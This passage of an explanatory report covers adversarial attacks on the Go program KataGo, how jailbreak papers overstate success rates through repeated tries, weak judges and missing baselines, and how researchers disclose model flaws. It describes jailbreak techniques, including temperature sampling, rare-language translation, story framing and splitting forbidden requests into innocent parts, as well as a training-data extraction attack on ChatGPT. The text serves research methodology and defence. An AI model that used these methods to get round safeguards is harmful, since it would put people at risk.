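| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
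| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The top two rows are for the patched KataGo. The unpatched version did slightly worse at 4,096 visits, losing 97.3% of 1,000 games. The 72% in the last row comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Still, 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so searching more is not a practical defense for ordinary users.

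This attack used much more computing power than the first, about 14% of what went into KataGo. In the summary of their public account, Gleave and colleagues report 94 wins in 100 games and 8% of the computing power, but in the body they report a 96% win rate and 14%. The researchers also replaced "Professional-Level" with "Superhuman" in the paper's title.

The second attack answered the complaint about scoring, because captured stones are removed under every set of rules. It worked even when KataGo used far more search than it needs to be superhuman, and Wu and many others in computer Go confirmed it. It did not answer the game theorists' objection, because textbook game theory would still lead one to expect even this larger weakness in a program trained by self-play.

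### Other programs and human players

The researchers tested whether they had only found a bug in KataGo by playing the same adversary, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The adversary was poorly prepared for both because its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo.

These rates are significant despite looking low, because Gleave and colleagues estimate that the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against such programs. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a February 2023 post about the attack, one of the researchers noted that a player who beat the world number one 3.5% of the time would rank in the world's top 250. The adversary is a much weaker player than that. Tony Wang, the first author and a Go novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game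 and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page on the team's website.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. His opponents were:

- JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the other he captured the ring but lost on points.
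- The same bot with a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a top human player would beat practically anyone. Pelrine won.
- KataGo and Leela Zero, each with 100,000 visits per move. He beat both.
- Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. He won six of nine games.

Pelrine had no computer help during these games. He needed only the general plan, which is much more useful to an attacker than a fixed sequence of moves. Other players soon used the plan against two other programs, Sai and FineArt. Someone can therefore study an attack on an open program and use it against one they cannot inspect.

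The February post started an argument about who deserved credit for the win. One commenter said the headline should credit the search, which had used perhaps 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's training, and that a player who relied on millions of queries to a copy of an opponent could hardly claim sole credit. The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. I find this comparison persuasive for Pelrine's games, because he had to recognise when the plan applied and carry it out during play.

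### Why KataGo misjudged the ring

In the same discussion, Wu offered an explanation based on the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the total can come back to where it started and be added again. After two circuits, the network might count ten liberties for a ring that has five.

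Wu had some evidence for this explanation. He took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the misjudgement generally disappeared. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right.

A better method would have won KataGo few extra games in training. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. A program that misplayed all of them would lose at most 0.1% of its ordinary games to the flaw, far too few to notice in a normal match, but an opponent who can produce a ring at will wins nearly every time. A program can therefore be better than every human on average and still have an exploitability close to the maximum.

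Gleave and colleagues went further. They noted that a DeepMind team had found a different exploit in a version of AlphaZero, the program on which KataGo's training is modelled, and called the two results strong evidence that the whole approach is intrinsically vulnerable. Two exploits are rather few to support that conclusion, and they would also fit Wu's explanation that the fault comes from one kind of network and scarce data.

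### The newspaper version

The press quickly covered the first attack. In mid-November 2022, Discover's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* reported that security specialists had hoped Go programs would be immune, and that it was "back to the drawing board". Go players were still arguing about whether passing too early counted as a defeat.

Much wider coverage came in February 2023, when the Financial Times reported Pelrine's 14 wins in *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023). The newspaper made clear that a computer had found the tactics and that Pelrine had played without direct computer support. But it presented the match as a contest between people and machines, and added that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, shared the weakness. The excerpt in Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* calls the result a "surprise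 reversal" of the 2016 match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

Details changed as other outlets reported the story. Choi told Korean readers in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* that no human had beaten a Go AI since Lee won his one game. TechSpot reported in *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* that Go players had been exploiting the flaw for months. On a forum for Go players, RobertJasiek complained in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the news article did not make clear which program had lost.

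Pelrine won by repeating one plan against programs that would otherwise have beaten him easily, so his wins did not show that people had caught up. Comparing them with AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee is misleading because AlphaGo won by playing better Go. Specialists had largely stopped disputing that the ring attack worked, and were discussing why it worked and whether more training would fix it.

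Extending the result to ChatGPT went beyond the experiments, none of which involved a language model. TechSpot paraphrased Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the paper, as saying that the win illustrated flaws in the deep-learning systems behind many current AIs, and that these systems are limited by their training and cannot think for themselves. His view may well be right, but a Go program miscounting a ring of stones is weak evidence for a claim about AI in general.

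### Three defences

Wu had begun retraining KataGo in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with a ring already on the board, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games in one test against a network from May 2023. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

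Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks, along with two of their own. In iterated adversarial training, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. For the other defence, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which does not have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. If Wu's account of the running total fully explained the failure, the new program should have judged rings correctly.

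They trained new adversaries against every defended program, and all of the defences failed at some level of search:

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round KataGo | Ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
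| Nine-round KataGo | Ring, same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round KataGo | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo needs to take one back. But Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position, so KataGo can't recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

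All the other attacks in the table were variations on the ring, differing mainly in its size and the shape of the stones inside it. Human players find them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. After nine rounds it beat every earlier adversary in the series, but a slightly different ring still defeated it.

The vision transformer took 563 GPU-days to train and was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search. With 32,768 visits, Tseng and colleagues judged it to be at top-human level, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. So convolutional networks are not the only cause of the blind spot, and may not be a cause at all. Wu had said in advance that he had no idea how a transformer would do. His other proposed cause, that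 rings are too rare in self-play for a program to learn about them, is consistent with the result, and Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack.

The defences made attacks harder. Against the original KataGo, an adversary that learned to win at low search soon won at high search too. The new adversary beat the nine-round KataGo 81% of the time at 512 visits, but still won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported the 81% in July 2024 without the search setting, so readers could not know that KataGo rarely lost with eight times as much search. The last adversary in the series did better at high search, but training it took 26% as much computing power as training the program it attacked.

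In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training a Go program against a large enough collection of attacks might make it fully robust, if someone could find the attacks with less computing power. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using a method that has mastered Stratego, a board game with far more possible games than Go. A deployed program could also keep learning while an attacker probes it, unlike the frozen programs attacked in the experiments.

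The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Wu had added positions from two of the new attacks to KataGo's training that February, but the ring attack still worked. Whether the networks of 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness is unknown, and finding out would require training a new adversary against one of them.

### What the result says about other systems

It should be relatively easy to build a robust program for Go. Tseng and colleagues point out that the program is already far stronger than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and resisting attacks does not conflict with playing well, whereas in image classification it can conflict with accuracy. Adam Gleave, who led the work, told Scientific American that if researchers could not solve the problem in Go, there was little chance of soon fixing similar problems such as jailbreaks in ChatGPT.

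Arguing from Go to harder cases assumes that Go is easier in every way that matters. The team acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself, while a chatbot learns from a huge variety of human writing and faces attackers from the day of its release. A chatbot's weaknesses may therefore have different causes and remedies. The Go result is much better evidence against a narrower belief, common before 2022, that adversarial weaknesses would disappear once a system became capable enough.

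The result also changed how the people involved use the word "superhuman". Gleave told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu said that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

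## How do attack papers overstate what they found?

An attack paper can describe a real failure and still overstate what it shows. The researchers may have given the attacker access that nobody outside a laboratory has, picked a weak or outdated target, used settings that favoured the attack, left out an obvious comparison, or counted useless outputs as successes, and readers can't detect any of these choices from the attack success rate alone.

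Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it is meaningful to compare two success rates. They object when a paper reports, say, 65% against 40% and concludes that one attack is better or one model safer, even though the two percentages measure different things. They do not object to attacks that only show that a failure exists, since these need no percentage.

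### One try or fifty

Suppose a jailbreak gets a harmful answer on 5% of tries, and the attacker tries 50 times on each target. If the tries are independent, all 50 fail with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the attack succeeds at least once on about 92% of targets. A paper could correctly report the success rate of this attack as either 5% per try or 92% per target.

The conversion from 5% to 92% also assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. Here are three sets of targets on which a single try succeeds 5% of the time on average:

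| Tries per target | Every target gives way on 5% of tries | Half give way on 10% of tries, half never | One in twenty always gives way, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

Nobody can therefore work out the many-try rate from the one-try rate alone, and a paper has to measure both.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-cited paper had compared the success rates of two jailbreaks after giving one of them far more attempts. The paper reported that its own jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Llama 2, against 31% for an earlier attack called GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, while GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. GCG was given one answer per request.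 Generation Exploitation was given 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and the most promising one was scored. If a request yields a harmful answer 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of yielding at least one.

When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two versions of Llama 2, a single answer was harmful about 20% of the time under almost all the settings. The settings made a difference only when each request was tried many times. A higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, gave a small chance of success to many requests that had practically none before. The average success rate stayed the same, but the best-of-49 rate rose, much as it does from right to left in the table.

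They also tested whether jailbreaks work better than repeating the original request. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries each but unmodified requests only one try each. When Chouldechova's group gave the unmodified requests 50 tries on Llama 2 7B at a very high temperature, 83% of them succeeded. In the earlier study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had reached less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Still, the earlier study had not shown that most of its jailbreaks worked better than repeating the unmodified request.

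Users of a chatbot's website usually can't change the temperature, so a test at an ordinary setting better reflects what they can do. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak, at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. None succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded within 100 tries, according to the strictest of three judges.

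The number of tries can even reverse a ranking. On a model called Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a jailbreak that keeps rewording the request succeeded 64% of the time, and one that wraps it in a story 32%. But the rewording attack could generate up to 25 answers per request and the story only one. With at most five answers each, the story succeeded 66% of the time and rewording 16%. (They had also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.)

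A many-try success rate can reflect real risk, because real attackers can ask again. For a service that never limits attempts, a many-try rate of 92% is closer to the actual risk than a one-try rate of 5%. The many-try rate becomes misleading when a paper omits the number of tries or compares it with a one-try rate.

### Answers that help nobody

Researchers rarely have time to read thousands of answers, so they use an automated judge, often another language model. If α is the true share of harmful outputs, t the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, then on average

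reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose 2% of outputs are harmful, and the judge flags all of them and 10% of the harmless ones. The reported rate is then 2% + 0.10 × 98% = 11.8%, nearly six times the true rate, and 83% of the reported successes are false. Repeated tries inflate the rate further. If the judge's mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 99.5% of the time, so an attack that never works can score almost 100%.

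A judge's errors can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate is 50% for both models and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful outputs and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. For the second model, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. They also cite a published case in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%.

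The crudest judges search the answer for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and count a success if they find none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can count useless answers as successes. An earlier paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, and printed the beginning of an answer that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained nothing anyone could act on.

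The StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 forbidden requests and a judge that scores how useful each answer is. A refusal scores 0. The judge rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and on how convincing it is, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. An answer rated 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing would score (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375, while a method that only checks for refusals would count it as a full success.

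To check the judges, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to jailbroken requests and compared the middle rating with each judge's score:

| Judge | Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Agreement with people's ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
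| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

In the last column, 1 means that the judge ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as people did, and −1 means the reverse order. The search for refusal phrases therefore tended to give higher scores to the jailbreaks that people thought worse. The designers ran these tests on their own judge, but the results also show that a rival, HarmBench, did almost as well.

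Souly and colleagues suspected that some answers that aren't refusals are useless because jailbreaks make models less capable. An ordinary model may also answer a jailbroken request badly because it is partly refusing, so they tested ability separately from willingness in two ways. They gave jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model trained to answer anything, and they applied the same 37 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. If a request is disguised in an unusual code, a model may answer only because it hasn't properly understood the request.

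Souly and colleagues conclude that jailbreak developers more often than not substantially exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work. Most of the 37 jailbreaks averaged below 0.2 on GPT-4o, usually far less than the original papers had reported. That gap could have other causes. An average score of 0.2 is not the same as a 20% success rate, and Souly and colleagues tested newer models, whose developers may have trained them against published attacks. The comparison with human raters is better evidence because it uses the same answers and changes only the judge.

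Their results don't show that the models were safe, either. The best single jailbreak averaged 0.74 on GPT-4o, and an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95. But even a perfect score doesn't show that the model made anyone more dangerous. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that raters could check the answers, and an attacker could presumably find those answers without the model.

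Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of judge still matters greatly. They ran eight jailbreaks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. Some of the average success rates were:

| Jailbreak | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Language model using StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
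| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight jailbreaks under two of the judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest, since the classifier gave translation a 62.7% success rate but gave the story no successes. Careless scoring can therefore also make a jailbreak look weaker than it is. Nguyen's group did not systematically check its own strictest judge against human ratings, so the 2.7% that judge gave translation may not be the true rate.

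### Baselines that nobody ran

Reviewers of other kinds of attack have found similar problems. In their review *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge"), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what each assumes about the attacker. They found that some papers claimed a new attack beat older ones when the new attack had been given more information.

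One such paper introduced an attack called ODS-RGF, which needed 1,242 queries to the target on average, while the older Square Attack needed 2,317. The comparison was uneven because ODS-RGF could also use four other image classifiers to guide its search, and Square Attack used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four classifiers. They first computed adversarial examples on those classifiers and tried them on the target, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which this failed. This simple combination of known methods needed 117 queries on average, about a tenth as many as ODS-RGF, and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

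They also tested attacks on services that return the classifier's top answer with a confidence score. Their own attack for this setting beat the best earlier one, but usually did worse than an attack that ignores the score. Since having more information should not make an attack worse, the best published attack in a little-studied setting may be weaker than the best possible one.

A missing baseline put in doubt a series of papers on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers seldom know exactly what a language model trained on, so many took text from before the model's training cut-off as likely members and newer text from the same source as non-members. They reported AUCs of up to 0.8. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5.

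Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, trained a simple classifier to separate texts a language model was trained on from texts it was not, using only the words in each text. The classifier did not use the language model, so it could not detect memorisation. It still often outscored the published attacks on six datasets that more than ten papers had used, including one from an earlier paper by Meeus. Old and new texts differ in vocabulary, for instance because the new ones mention recent events, so an attack can separate them without revealing anything about the training data.

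This means only that the tests couldn't show whether the attacks detect membership. Language models can memorise text, but to measure how well an attack detects membership, researchers would need members and non-members that differ in nothing else.

A baseline also has to isolate what is new in an attack. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attackers who exploit the explanations some services give with their predictions. They argue that each attacker should be compared with the same attacker without the explanation. Many of the studies also changed the search method or the query strategy, so nobody can tell how much the explanation contributed.

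They also complain that the label "black-box" covers very different attackers. In one study, copying a digit classifier to 95% accuracy took 1,000 queries when the service returned only labels, but 10 when it returned gradients to explain its predictions. The classifier's parameters were hidden in both cases, so a paper could call either attack black-box.

### Easy targets and favourable settings

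Some tests are easy because the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly forbidden requests from the study of 17 jailbreaks. One was a question about using adult dating apps successfully, which no reasonable reading of a developer's policy prohibits. The study had reported success rates above 80% for political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova's group judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one of the ten requests in that category and clearly not violate it for two, and that the other seven were borderline.

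When a dataset contains many similar requests, a paper can also count nearly the same success many times. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular dataset, asked how to make a bomb.

Attacks that work on old models can fail on new ones. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. A paper that tests only an older model shows that the method worked on that model, which can be scientifically useful, but it doesn't show that the method works on today's language models in general. The critics' experiments have the same limitation, since Nguyen's and Chouldechova's groups both used Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Those experiments show that the number of tries or the judge can change a result, but their percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

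An attack paper can overstate its findings through its choice of settings as much as through its choice of target. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Each sends only gradients, which indicate how the model should change. A gradient inversion attack tries to reconstruct the private data from those gradients. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) cites a review by Carletti and colleagues as evidence that these attacks are often strongest when each gradient comes from a single training example.

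Reconstructing one photograph perfectly from its gradients proves that gradients can leak private data, but not that an attacker could recover photographs from a system that always sends gradients averaged over many. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies each pixel xⱼ by a weight and adds a bias. For any unit in that layer, let d be the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output. The gradient is d × xⱼ for the weight on pixel j and d for the bias, so an attacker who sees both can divide the first by the second and recover the pixel exactly, provided d isn't zero. If a phone averages its gradients over 32 photographs, the same division gives only a weighted blend of the 32, and the attacker needs a cleverer method to separate them.

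Zhang objects that an attack can count as a success even if it breaks only one version of one model under favorable conditions. That standard is fair if the paper claims only that a failure is possible. A paper that claims deployed systems are at risk needs to show the attack working under the conditions in which people use them.

### Would a real attacker bother?

Gilmer and colleagues raised the broadest objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). According to a summary on the personal blog Modern Descartes (*An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review*, 2018), they looked for a real situation in which an attacker must make a change too small for people to notice, and reported finding no convincing one. Spammers and malware authors only need their messages or programs to keep working. Someone uploading a pirated film needs it to remain watchable,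 but can crop or rotate the picture. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can hang a branch in front of it, and mud hides a number plate from a traffic camera more easily than a computed pattern does.

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues pointed to evidence that actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against more elaborate attacks.

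Suya's group found a related mismatch in research on black-box attacks. In most work on attackers who can't query the target, the attacker has data much like the target's training data, or models trained on such data. The group thought a more likely attacker would have many internet images that only roughly resemble the target's training images, and found very little research on that case.

Defenders of the simplified problem, such as Rando and colleagues, describe robustness to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. An attacker who can alter an image in any way can also alter it slightly. If only 45% of images survive small changes, no more than 45% can survive an attacker who can also rotate the picture. Researchers can measure progress on the narrow problem precisely. If they can't solve it, Rando and colleagues see little hope for the wider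 one.

The argument is valid only if the real attacker can make the small changes. Someone who uploads an image file controls every pixel, but someone putting a sticker on a stop sign does not, so a classifier could fail the pixel test and still withstand stickers.

A defence that passes the test can still make a classifier worse on ordinary inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues complain that many defences do. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues got 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs wrong, against about 5% for ordinary classifiers of the time. An attacker who tries one unaltered photograph after another until the classifier makes a mistake would need about 8 on average with the adversarially trained network and 20 with the ordinary one, so the defence harms an operator who faces only that attacker.

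The necessary-test argument therefore justifies using small pixel changes to check a defence whose designers claim it resists them, but it doesn't justify opening a paper on pixel changes with a warning about car crashes unless the researchers also show that somebody could cause a crash with such changes and would have no easier way to do so.

### Language models make success harder to define

Both sides of this dispute agree that an attack on an image has worked if the change is within the limit and the label is wrong. Rando and colleagues argue that there is no such agreement for language models. If a chatbot repeats a harmful text at the request of the user who supplied it, the output is harmful but the attack has revealed nothing. Nobody has a clear rule for which prompts count as real attacks. Human raters don't settle the matter either, because people who aren't experts can't reliably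 tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

An attack that confuses the target model may also confuse the automated judge, which then marks a harmful answer as harmless. A designer could also build the judge into the defence and block every answer it flags. The defence would then get a perfect score from that judge, even if it let through harmful answers that the judge missed.

Developers often patch a commercial model soon after someone reports an attack, and may not announce the change. A second team that gets a lower success rate with the same attack can't tell whether the first team exaggerated or the model improved.

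Some attacks on language models are easier to score. In a prompt injection, the attacker may want an assistant to send an email, and researchers can check whether it did. But according to Rando and colleagues, many studies only simulate the assistant's environment and still use a language model to judge whether the attack worked.

Rando and colleagues argue that an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent questions and assemble the answers. They are replying to researchers who think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot must never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. A judge that scored the answers to those innocent questions one at a time would rate them all harmless, so the reported success rate could be zero even though the attacker got all the forbidden information.

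### What a paper should report

Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real security risk or trying to advance scientific understanding, and they want reviewers to judge the paper accordingly. A paper about a real risk can be valuable without a precise measure of harm if the danger is clear and immediate. A paper meant to advance understanding should address a problem narrow enough to measure well.

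For success rates, Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what counts as success and which requests the result should represent. They also ask researchers to compare only rates that measure the same thing, confirm that answering the requests would really be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Nguyen and colleagues want papers to report the number of tries, the stopping rule, and any other models the attack uses as well. They ask researchers to test unmodified requests with the same number of tries and to plot how success grows with that number. They also say the model that judges the final answers should not be the one that guided the attack, although it was for two of the jailbreaks in their own study.

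A jailbreak paper that followed this advice might report that its attack produced a harmful answer on 5% of tries, and at least one harmful answer within 50 tries for 92% of 300 requests. It would also report that 40% of the requests produced a harmful answer within 50 tries when left unmodified. (These numbers are invented.) It would say that two people had checked a sample of the answers, and how often the judge was wrong. A reader could then see that repeated tries alone account for a good part of the 92%.

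An average score is also less precise when it comes from fewer requests. Souly and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, an average over their 313 requests is accurate to within about 5 percentage points, with 90% confidence. The same formula gives about 12 points for the 50 requests in Nguyen's study. Many attacks also come in variants, and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) that a success rate for one variant is incomplete without the spread across the others.

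The reviews recommend more specialised checks. Suya and colleagues would compare black-box attacks only under the same threat model. They would give attacks that compute examples in advance equal running time instead of an equal number of steps, because a step can take much longer in one attack than in another. For membership inference, Meeus and colleagues suggest using models whose developers have published a random split between training and test data, or planting random sequences in the training data. Either method removes the difference in dates that a word count can detect.

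Researchers often can't make these corrections after publication. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently defined the success rate ambiguously and often left its calculation out of the released code. They had to run new experiments because the records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. If a paper releases the outcome of every attempt, others can recalculate its success rate for a different number of tries. If it also releases the model's answers, they can recalculate the rate with a better judge.

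## How much of an attack should be published, and who should hear first?

Publishing every prompt and answer lets other researchers check an attack, but it also lets anyone repeat it. The standard compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the developer about a flaw before they publish it. This works when the developer can fix the flaw before publication, which is often impossible with machine-learning models.

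### How software researchers disclose a flaw

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher finds a flaw, testing only systems that the developer has opened to testing. If the flaw exposes other people's data, the researcher stops, reports it immediately and deletes any copies.
2. The researcher sends the developer a private report with enough detail to reproduce the failure.
3. The two sides agree on a period of secrecy. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, give the usual length as 90 days.
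4. The developer reproduces the flaw, writes a fix and gets it to users.
5. The researcher publishes the details, so that other developers can avoid the same mistake.

Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix the flaw before attackers read about it, and a deadline stops the developer from ignoring the report. Waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the flaw. If the chance of that is 10% each month, the chance over three months is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Users may gladly accept that risk in return for a fix, but they gain nothing from the delay if no fix is possible.

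Carlini decides how to disclose his attacks based on how easily the flaws can be patched. Website flaws are among the easiest, because the developer can protect every user at once by changing the code on a server. Broken ciphers are at the other extreme, because a patch can't protect encrypted files that have already been copied. He gives developers time to fix patchable flaws and publishes unpatchable ones immediately, perhaps after warning the most exposed targets.

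Other circumstances can justify a much longer wait. As a first-year student at Berkeley, Carlini found that he could change another student's enrolment if that student visited a web page he controlled. The flaw could in principle be patched, but everyone who had built the enrolment system had left. He kept the flaw from the public for four years because it was easy to exploit and he thought publishing it would protect nobody. Students had no other system to use, and no other university was likely to adopt this one.

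Sometimes a researcher can't find anyone to report a flaw to. For this reason, as of June 2024, Carlini had been withholding details of a flaw in Malaysia's immigration system for several months.

### Why models fit the procedure badly

Developers can usually fix a software bug by replacing the faulty code, but when a chatbot complies with a request it should refuse, there is no faulty line to replace. The developer can block the reported prompt, add a filter or train the model further, but slightly different prompts may still work. If the model is open, the copies that people have already downloaded stay unchanged.

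An attack that transfers between models also affects many developers at once. If nine developers each have an independent 80% chance of fixing a flaw within 90 days, the chance that all nine finish in time is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. If any of them misses the deadline, the researcher must either publish while some models are still vulnerable or keep waiting. A developer that announces its fix early may also reveal the attack to people who can use it on the other eight models.

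A company that hosts a chatbot can also change it overnight without telling anyone, which is one reason Rando and colleagues found attacks on commercial models hard to reproduce. Ordinary software comes in numbered versions, so anyone who keeps the old one can run an attack on the old and new versions and see whether a fix works. Longpre and colleagues point out that even when a tester sees an attack on a chatbot fail, it is hard to tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it or the interface cut off the answer.

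A silent fix may therefore look more thorough than it is. If the developer has only blocked the prompts in the report, those prompts will fail while close variants still work. A researcher with 20 working prompts could check for this by reporting ten and testing all 20 again later. If only the reported ten have stopped working, the weakness is still there. However, the developer has only half the prompts to work from until the test is over.

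### Attacks that developers could fix

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) closely followed the disclosure procedure used for software flaws after finding a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes prompts that made GPT-3.5 Turbo abandon its chatbot style and output text it had memorised. The team recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200 in queries. They discovered the flaw on 11 July, reported it to OpenAI 50 days later, on 30 August, and waited another 90 days, until 28 November, to make it public.

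In early August, several other people independently found the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it. They didn't realise that the model was repeating its training data, so the later delay kept only that part of the finding secret.

Carlini says he normally publishes extraction attacks as soon as he finds them, since a delay only gives other people time to train models on sensitive data and release them. He made an exception for ChatGPT because OpenAI could change the service. Such a change can block a prompt, but the memorised text stays in the model, and a different prompt might still extract it.

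Extraction attacks also affect people who have no part in the disclosure. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports an attack on OpenAI's GPT-2 that recovered one person's full name, address and phone number. The researchers told OpenAI what they had found and decided that the benefits of publicizing the attack outweighed the harm, although doing so meant revealing some sensitive information. They had deliberately chosen a model whose training data came from public web pages. The same decision would be much harder for a model trained on private medical records.

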